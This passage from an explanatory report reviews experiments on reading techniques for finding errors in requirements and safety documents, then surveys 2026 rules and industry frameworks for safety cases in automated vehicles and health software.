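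A smaller experiment found a similar advantage for separate perspectives in inspecting design diagrams. In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999) studied 18 practitioners on a training course, none of whom had taken part in an inspection before. Teams of three inspected designs for an online quiz and a shop's sales system, which had 21 and 19 known errors respectively. Teams found 58% of the errors when their members read as designer, tester and implementer, and 43% when all three used a checklist (p = 0.025). Finding each error took an average of 56 minutes of the team's time with separate roles and 132 minutes with the checklist. With only six teams, these averages are imprecise.

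### Replications that disagree

Regnell and colleagues summarise three other experiments on perspective-based reading, all with students and the same two general documents. At Kaiserslautern, 51 students took part in two runs, and both individuals and simulated teams found significantly more errors with a perspective than without guidance. At Maryland, 66 students also found more errors with a perspective, but fewer per hour. At Trondheim, 48 students used either the original instructions or a more detailed version. The detailed version took longer and did not increase the share of errors found.

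Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, including Basili, repeated the experiment twice in Brazil, with 18 undergraduates each time, in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (2004). Simulated teams did not find significantly more errors with perspectives than with a checklist (p = 0.33 and 0.14). Across both replications, individuals found 13.8% of the errors with a perspective and 11.7% with the checklist, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). All the students used the checklist first, so any benefit from practice should have helped the perspectives.

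Results from such small experiments are unstable. For example, in the first replication, the students who read the parking-garage document with a checklist together found 20 of its 32 errors, and those who read it with perspectives found 14. In the second, the checklist readers found 14 and the perspective readers found 20.

The students in Brazil found far fewer errors than NASA's developers, perhaps because they had little experience and many were reading in a foreign language. With perspectives, they found 3.9 errors per hour, compared with 3.0 without them (p = 0.04), whereas the Maryland students had worked more slowly with perspectives. The evidence on speed is therefore mixed, like the evidence on the number of errors found.

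Another way to divide the work is by type of error, so that one reader looks for missing functions and another for inconsistent data. According to Regnell and colleagues, two experiments found that this helped, two found that it did not, and one found an advantage for only one of its documents. Hayes, who combined the five experiments' results, noted that both successful experiments took place in the United States, where drivers were more familiar with cruise control, the subject of one document. The data could not confirm that familiarity explained the difference. If it did, readers need to be familiar with the kind of system they are reviewing before dividing the work this way helps them.

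### Different perspectives or clearer instructions?

At Bosch, the perspectives changed two things at once. The two readers did different jobs, and each had to produce something, such as test cases, instead of answering yes-or-no questions. Better results could have come from either change. An experiment could separate them with four groups:

| | Same role for every reader | Different roles |
|---|---|---|
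| General instructions | Usual reading | Readers told only which role to take |
| Detailed task | Every reader devises tests, for example | Perspective-based reading |

None of these experiments included all four groups, but some compared parts of the table. The calculation from the Lund data covers the bottom row, where everyone had a detailed task. Teams with different roles did little or no better than teams with the same role. NASA's individual results are consistent with this. A single reader has only one perspective, so the improvement from 24.6% to 32.1% can't have come from differences between readers.

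In the Trondheim experiment, students who already had a task gained nothing from more detail about it, which limits what one can expect from instructions. The benefit may come from having something definite to produce.

Laitenberger and colleagues favour the other explanation. They argue that a perspective makes a reader more likely to find some errors and less likely to find others, so the benefit should appear more in teams than in individuals. That would fit the results at Bosch and in the design experiment, but a group whose members all devised test cases would have been a fairer comparison than a group using a checklist.

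This evidence supports giving each reader a task more strongly than it supports giving readers different tasks. For a safety case, the people who run the cars could draft a maintenance schedule that satisfies every condition in the argument about the camera. They would then have to ask how clean the lens must be, a question they might never raise if they were given a shorter document and no task.

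### Writing out what a requirement assumes

Engineers at the Japanese space agency, JAXA, took part in an experiment closer to safety cases. Kakimoto, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Explication and evaluation of general safety requirements using GSN*, started from NASA's safety requirements for computers that control hazards on the International Space Station. These requirements are short and general, and they leave out things that people who have been through earlier safety reviews know about their meaning.

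One requirement is that the computer must start up in a known, safe state. Reviewers expect the system to be safe from the moment someone switches it on, but a newcomer could think it only has to be safe once it has finished starting. What counts as "safe" also depends on the system, so no general document can define it.

The researchers rewrote the requirements in GSN, using records from Japan's laboratory module and cargo spacecraft for the station. At least two developers with experience of safety reviews checked each one several times. For the start-up requirement, the new version includes separate claims that the system is safe throughout start-up and remains safe if start-up goes wrong. It leaves the definition of "safe" open, but adds a claim that everyone involved has agreed on one. A team that has never discussed the definition cannot support that claim. The added claim therefore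 directly addresses the problem of two groups using the same word differently.

Twenty JAXA engineers then reviewed a fictional hazard report based on the cargo spacecraft. The report listed ways the system could behave unexpectedly, with the applicable requirement and planned countermeasure for each. Some of the requirements and countermeasures contained errors. Ten engineers used the original prose requirements and ten used the GSN version. The engineers answered four questions, and an answer counted as correct only if the engineer found the error and corrected the countermeasure.

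| | GSN with assumptions written out | Original prose |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Average time (limit 40 minutes) | 38.4 minutes | 33.7 minutes |
| Correlation between score and confidence in finding errors | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Correlation between score and confidence in correcting them | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The difference in scores was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the GSN group took 14% longer. The extra time needed may be greater than that, because the group's average was close to the time limit and some engineers may have wanted longer.

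The paper's figures are inconsistent. An increase from 1.9 to 2.4 is 26%, as the Japanese summary states, but the English summary gives 23%. A later table gives the GSN group an average of 2.78, which would make the increase 46%. Leaving out one low scorer would not explain the higher average, because ten people averaging 2.4 score 24 points in total, and nine averaging 2.78 would score 25. Every version shows an increase, but its size is uncertain.

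Engineers with the prose requirements tended to rate their own performance higher than the GSN group did, although they scored lower. Their confidence also had little relation to their scores, while in the GSN group the more confident engineers tended to score higher. This could matter a great deal, because a reviewer who is wrong but confident will approve the report when doubt might have led them to ask a colleague. With ten people in each group, however, the correlations are very imprecise. Only one of the four exceeds the value of about 0.63 needed to differ significantly from zero, and the differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

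The experiment does not show whether GSN itself helped, because the GSN group also had information from earlier projects that the prose group lacked. A third group with the same information in prose would have separated the effect of the diagram from that of the information. The information seems more likely to have helped, since an engineer who reads that the system must be safe throughout start-up does not need a diagram to apply it. If so, teams that prefer text and tables, as several of the practitioners interviewed by Cheng and colleagues did, could get the same benefit without GSN.

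Kakimoto and colleagues judged the answers themselves, using fixed criteria and several markers. Unlike NASA's researchers, they do not report hiding from the markers which version an engineer had used. They also warn that their GSN version contains only what earlier projects had recorded and cannot guarantee that a system meets the requirements.

### Notation and confirmation bias

GSN may also encourage confirmation bias in the people who write safety cases, meaning that they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. BlackBerry QNX, a supplier of software for embedded systems, refers in a white paper to "some evidence" that using GSN leads to this bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. But the author of a prose safety case usually starts with the same aim, so a comparison between notations is needed to show that the problem is specific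 to GSN.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether notation influences an argument's structure. Structure is only part of the problem, since two arguments with different structures can omit the same unwelcome evidence. Hobbs considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Hawkins points to a cause unrelated to notation: teams that see the safety case as paperwork tend to write it after the system is finished, when they have reason to defend what they have built.

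The concern about bias is compatible with the JAXA result, because JAXA's engineers were looking for errors in somebody else's report, with requirements that others had written. The same diagram could help a reviewer find errors and still encourage an author to overlook them. Some teams attach written doubts to their claims, and this is a reason to have somebody other than the authors raise those doubts.

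### From cash machines to learned components

These experiments measured how well people find errors in documents. Many of the errors were omissions, contradictions or incorrect facts, all of which can also occur in a safety case for a learned component. SMIRK's safety case, for example, gave two different limits for the same test. A reviewer who had to write that test would probably have noticed the contradiction, so this part of the evidence should apply reasonably well to safety cases.

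It applies less well to assumptions that a reader can recognise as wrong only with knowledge from outside the document, such as the assumption that the lens is clean. In the NASA and Lund experiments, people with similar backgrounds took on different roles for a few hours, which gave them new questions to ask but no new knowledge. In a real project, the data scientists, engineers and operations staff would each bring facts that the others lack.

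The experiments may therefore underestimate the value of having different people read a safety case. Basili and colleagues expected an underestimate for a similar reason, because they assigned perspectives at random in the main run instead of matching them to the developers' jobs. However, neither they nor Fabbri and colleagues found that people with more experience in a role did better when they read from that perspective. But years in a job only roughly measure relevant knowledge, and nobody had planted errors that only a tester or a user could recognise.

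The JAXA result depends on somebody already knowing the assumptions. Kakimoto and colleagues had records of past safety reviews and access to people who had discussed the same requirements for years, and they point out that extracting the knowledge would be harder without these. A team building a new kind of learned component may have no such history, although for a second or third version of a product, incident logs and earlier reviews could supply it.

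Safety cases can also be far longer than the documents in these experiments. The general documents had 16 or 17 pages, and NASA's developers found 27 pages too long for one session. Experiments on such short documents show little about how much effort views would save readers of a safety case, or how much the views would hide from them.

Every reader in these experiments had the whole document, so the results do not support withholding parts of a safety case from anyone. They fit better with sharing the whole safety case and giving each group a specific task, which needs no special software.

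A direct test would start with one safety case for a system with a learned component. Researchers would plant mismatches in it, such as test conditions that differ from the conditions in use. Each team would include a data scientist, an engineer and a member of the operations staff. Some teams would read the whole case, some would read the whole case with a task for each role, and in the rest each member would receive a separate view of the case. The researchers would count the mismatches each team found and the hours it spent.

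Such an experiment would need many people. Suppose that views changed the share of mismatches found by 12 percentage points, and that results varied between teams with a standard deviation of 16 points, as in the first Bosch run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (16 / 12)² ≈ 28 teams.

That is 84 people in each group, or 252 for all three. Basili and colleagues put the cost of a developer's time at $500 a day or more in the 1990s, so one day of this experiment would cost at least $126,000. Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each team read two safety cases in different ways, as the Bosch developers did with code, but they would first have to write a second safety case of similar difficulty.

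## Safety cases required by law and published by companies

When a safety case supports an application for approval, its most important reader usually works outside the company that wrote it. The rules differ on who writes the case, how much of it that reader receives, and whether anyone must compare the assumptions different groups made.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because two treaties govern vehicle standards. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a second agreement, including the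 United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that members of the second agreement should start putting some or all of the text into their national rules, or explain in writing why they can't.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead put the start about a month after the vote. No car has yet been approved under the regulation, so there is no accident record.

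The manufacturer writes the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says the safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. NHTSA lists the safety case as one of six parts of the draft. The others cover driving, interactions with users, test environments, monitoring after release and the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how it finds risks, assigns responsibility for them and learns from incidents. Uber's weaknesses before the Tempe crash were largely in safety management.

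The system must also drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulations, summarises proposed guidance that favours no single method of applying this standard and lets each manufacturer explain its own. One company could use crash statistics for a population of drivers and another could use a model of how an alert driver behaves, so their top claims would have the same wording but different meanings.

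The authority that approves the car, or a technical service it appoints, checks the manufacturer's work. According to Sidley, authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach suits learned components, because a developer could train a car to pass any fixed list of tests. It also makes approval depend heavily on the assessor's skill.

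Authorities may differ in that skill. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply in countries that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A careless review in one country could therefore allow a car with a flawed safety case onto the roads of several others.

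### What a UN assessor would compare

A separate guidance document will explain how to apply the rules but will not add obligations. Its drafts show what assessors may look for. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that assessors can choose their own tests from the claims in the safety case and run them inside the operating domain, at its boundary or outside it. The manufacturer's description of that domain should cover dependencies between conditions. For example, a car might drive safely in heavy rain and at 100 km/h, but not at 100 km/h in heavy rain. If data scientists have tested the two conditions separately and operations staff send cars onto motorways in heavy rain, a written dependency would show that the cars are being used in an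 untested combination.

To judge whether the tests cover enough, assessors can consider the operating environment, the driving skills the car needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. A footnote in the draft warns that none of these is sufficient alone. Tests with users should include the range of people likely to use the system, not only engineers, because developers easily assume that other people will understand the system as well as they do.

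An assessor who bases tests on the claims will test the system with a dirty lens only if a claim mentions lenses or the assessor happens to think of it.

The guidance on communication inside the company became less demanding as experts revised it. In an earlier draft, the purpose of one requirement was to ensure "effective communication channels". A July 2026 proposal focused instead on whether internal and external channels exist. An assessor can check that channels exist much more easily than that they are effective, but a company could satisfy the new wording with a channel that nobody reads.

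The regulation's assessment section also differs from the sections that set requirements. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a list of these differences that the United Kingdom submitted in September 2026. Some requirements have no matching assessment, and some assessments have no matching requirement. An assessor who works only from the assessment section could overlook a requirement that the manufacturer had also missed.

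### How experience on the road reaches the case

Manufacturers must monitor their cars after release and report on the cars' performance, and the cars must carry a data recorder. The draft guidance calls for a root cause analysis if a car crashes during approval testing. If the driving system contributed to the crash, the manufacturer must show that it has dealt with the cause before approval.

One proposal ties these reports closely to the safety case. A car would count as having failed to reach a safe state if it did not respond as the manufacturer had documented there. This rule would identify cars that depart from their design, but not cars whose design is poor. The Cruise taxi, for example, was carrying out its programmed response when it dragged a pedestrian. The experts postponed the related question of cars whose stopping place contributes to a collision before they move away.

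The European Commission has tested measurements that might give earlier warning. It used data from SHRP2, a large study of ordinary drivers in the United States, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5.

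These results come from human drivers, and a learned system may fail where a person would not. Measuring following distance would not have revealed that Uber's software kept discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions. Even a good indicator shows only that risk has risen, and someone then has to work out which assumption no longer holds.

### Suppliers and single-model drivers

Carmakers may buy a driving system from another company, which makes it harder to decide which company should argue each part of the safety case. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined whether authorities could approve the driving system separately from the car. The supplier would then go through one independent audit instead of repeating it for every vehicle model. They also list three difficulties: the requirements are hard to split, one company may withhold information from the other,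 and legal responsibility could become unclear. Their suggested compromise includes shared requirements for safety management and validation in actual vehicles.

Validation in the vehicle is the part most likely to catch a mismatch between the supplier's assumptions and the carmaker's design. For example, the supplier may have assumed a camera height or a braking distance that the carmaker has changed. A test in the finished car can reveal the effect even if neither company has disclosed the assumption.

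Some newer systems have fewer internal boundaries to document. Japan has asked for work on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Such a system has no separate classifier whose output a prediction team could misunderstand, and more of its assumptions lie in the training data. However, investigators may find it harder to reproduce a failure or trace its cause.

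The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI that covers data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. It would regulate how the organisation works and avoid a new approval for each model update. This would make frequent retraining practical, but the manufacturer would have to judge whether an update has undermined an assumption in the approved case. A new UN working group is due to start on the second phase of the rules in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and draft changes are due by January 2029.

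### California's description for the regulator

California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each stage of testing, and heavy vehicles 500,000. Before commercial deployment, the manufacturer must also prepare a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

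The mileage cannot establish safety without an argument. If a car averages λ crashes per million miles, its chance of completing 50,000 miles without one is e^(−0.05λ). To find the highest rate that a crash-free test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set

e^(−0.05λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 60.

That is about 30 times the US average for conventional vehicles. For a heavy truck with 500,000 miles, the limit is 6, still about three times that average.

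California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires evidence in five areas: functional safety, which concerns faults; safety of the intended function, which concerns inadequate designs, as in the Cruise crash; AI safety; cybersecurity; and operational safety. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV included AI safety because machine learning brings its own risks and industry practice increasingly treats them separately.

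The description must also cover certain core elements, or justify leaving any out. The January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 14. The DMV does not assign them to roles, so the first column of the table is a judgement about who would know most about each one.

| Likely holder of the information | Core elements |
|---|---|
| Engineers | System design; integration with the vehicle; interactions between people and the system; cybersecurity |
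| Data scientists and engineers | Validation and verification testing |
| Operations staff | Fleet operations and maintenance; remote operations; incident response; response after a crash; interactions with emergency services |
| Several groups | Use case; operating domain; safety management; misuse |

Operations staff, who were scarce in the interview studies, have the largest share of this list. Training data has no element of its own and would have to appear under AI safety or testing.

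In one place, the draft requires manufacturers to combine what engineers and operations staff know by describing how quickly remote assistants respond, the average and maximum communication delays, and the tests showing that operations remain robust despite those delays. Such a description might have revealed that Cruise's car did not wait long enough for remote staff to connect.

Maintenance has no equivalent safeguard. A manufacturer could describe its cleaning schedule under fleet operations and its test images under validation without anyone noticing that the two descriptions are inconsistent about dirty lenses. The closest general safeguard is that manufacturers must explain how their safety management system uses feedback loops across all areas. A good feedback loop might catch the dirty lenses, but the definition doesn't require anyone to compare the elements with one another.

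The DMV sees only part of the case. It asks for an account of how the evidence supports the argument, rather than all the evidence, which it says may be "highly technical and voluminous". It can request more information and consult outside experts. In effect, the manufacturer prepares a view of the safety case for one reader and chooses what to leave out. The DMV also does not prescribe a single safety standard, so its staff may receive cases with quite different structures. As with generated views, requiring manufacturers to include the assumptions behind every main claim would be safer.

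A manufacturer that applies to change its operating parameters must submit an updated case and, for most light vehicles, complete another 25,000 miles. But retraining can change how a car behaves even when its permitted speeds, roads and weather stay the same. The DMV expects manufacturers to refine the case throughout the system's life, which leaves them to recognise when a new model has made part of it out of date. Inside Global Tech notes that the new rules do not change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

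### England's paired cases for health software

England's health service requires clinical safety cases from both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital. The manufacturer writes its case under the standard DCB0129. The deploying organisation writes another under DCB0160, covering the system as its own staff will use it. Both standards have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each organisation must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards and the measures that control them.

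The manufacturer gives its safety case report and hazard log to the hospital, which uses them as a starting point. Some of the manufacturer's controls depend on the hospital to do things such as train staff or configure the software in a certain way. The hospital has to decide whether it can provide these controls, and it has to add any hazards that arise locally. This resembles an assumption–guarantee contract between organisations, although people write and check it in ordinary language.

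Suppose a company sells an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. The tool's safety case may accept occasional errors because a doctor will read every note before signing it. A hospital that plans to use the tool in ten-minute appointments knows whether its doctors will have time to do this. If they won't, its safety officer should notice the problem when checking the manufacturer's log against the clinic's timetable. If the officer instead copies "clinician reviews the note" into the hospital's log as an existing control, both safety cases will look complete but will rely on a check that the doctors don't have time to make.

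Of the legal arrangements described here, the English one comes closest to requiring one group to examine another's assumptions, because the people who will run the system must write their own safety argument. It is less effective at bringing out what only the manufacturer knows. Both standards apply to AI products used as health IT, but the versions published in 2018 had no separate requirements for training data. A hospital could receive a hazard log with no record of which patients were missing from the data, and its safety officer would have little reason to check whether the local population includes such patients.

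### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Two American companies published outlines of their safety cases before California required one. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, described its approach in 2023. The top claim in its safety case is that there is no unreasonable risk, and it considers hazards in three layers: architectural (the design of the vehicle and its systems), behavioural (how the car drives) and operational (the service in use). Learned components mainly affect the first two layers, and the work of fleet staff belongs mostly to the third.

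Waymo also assesses the credibility of the case itself, including the quality of its argument and evidence. Such a review could look across all three layers and find problems that examining each layer separately would miss. A dirty lens, for example, involves maintenance in the operational layer, camera hardware in the architectural layer and missed pedestrians in the behavioural layer.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published its framework in 2021. Its top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five branches support it:

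- Proficient: the vehicle drives safely in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it remains safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company finds and corrects safety problems.
- Resilient: it copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the organisation behind it deserves trust.

A learned detector's test results would belong mostly under the first branch. Reports from operations staff would go under the third, so somebody might discover there that an assumption under the first was false.

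Both companies published the structure of their arguments without the completed cases or the evidence behind them. An outsider can see that Aurora's structure has a place for problems found in operation but can't check which problems reached the engineers or what changed as a result. Similarly, a published outline can list the topics on which groups' assumptions ought to agree, but the assumptions themselves, which might conflict, are in documents that only the company and perhaps its assessors have read.

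### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, a technical standard first published in 2020, gives more detailed advice on the contents of a safety case for autonomous products such as driverless cars. It lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning, training data, maintenance and the people who interact with the vehicle, but does not set a minimum standard for how well the car drives. It also requires an independent assessment.

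UL 4600 addresses doubtful assumptions partly through safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. A company that had recognised the risk of dirty lenses could monitor how often they occur and treat a rise as evidence against the claim that its detector works on the road. An assessor from outside the groups that wrote the case also reads it, but whether they compare the maintenance schedule with the test images depends on how carefully they work.

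ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Its users derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the surrounding system, set requirements for the datasets, build an argument that the component meets its requirements, and plan for monitoring after release. The first step is a useful point for a check because safety engineers and data scientists must both understand what the component is for.

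### Too few records for a comparison

The rules and published frameworks show that safety cases have become a normal part of approving automated vehicles and health software. California's new records will only partly show whether safety cases reduce failures. In the same set of rules, the DMV stopped collecting reports of disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. It had good reason to stop, since many disengagements were precautionary and had little to do with safety. The replacement measures include system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck in traffic. They were introduced together with the safety case requirement, so there is no earlier data to compare them with.

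Collision reports go back further, but the cars, their software and the streets they serve have all changed over the same period, so a fall in collisions could have many causes. Waymo's researchers have reported fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same areas. That is evidence about the cars, but it doesn't show what the safety case contributed, because human drivers differ from Waymo's cars in nearly every other way as well.

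Regulators could collect better evidence from the incidents they already investigate by recording, for each serious failure, which assumption was wrong, whether it appeared in the safety case, and whether another group had known it was wrong. The DMV could start such a record without a new experiment, because it will receive descriptions of safety cases and reports of collisions and system failures, and can demand more information about an incident.
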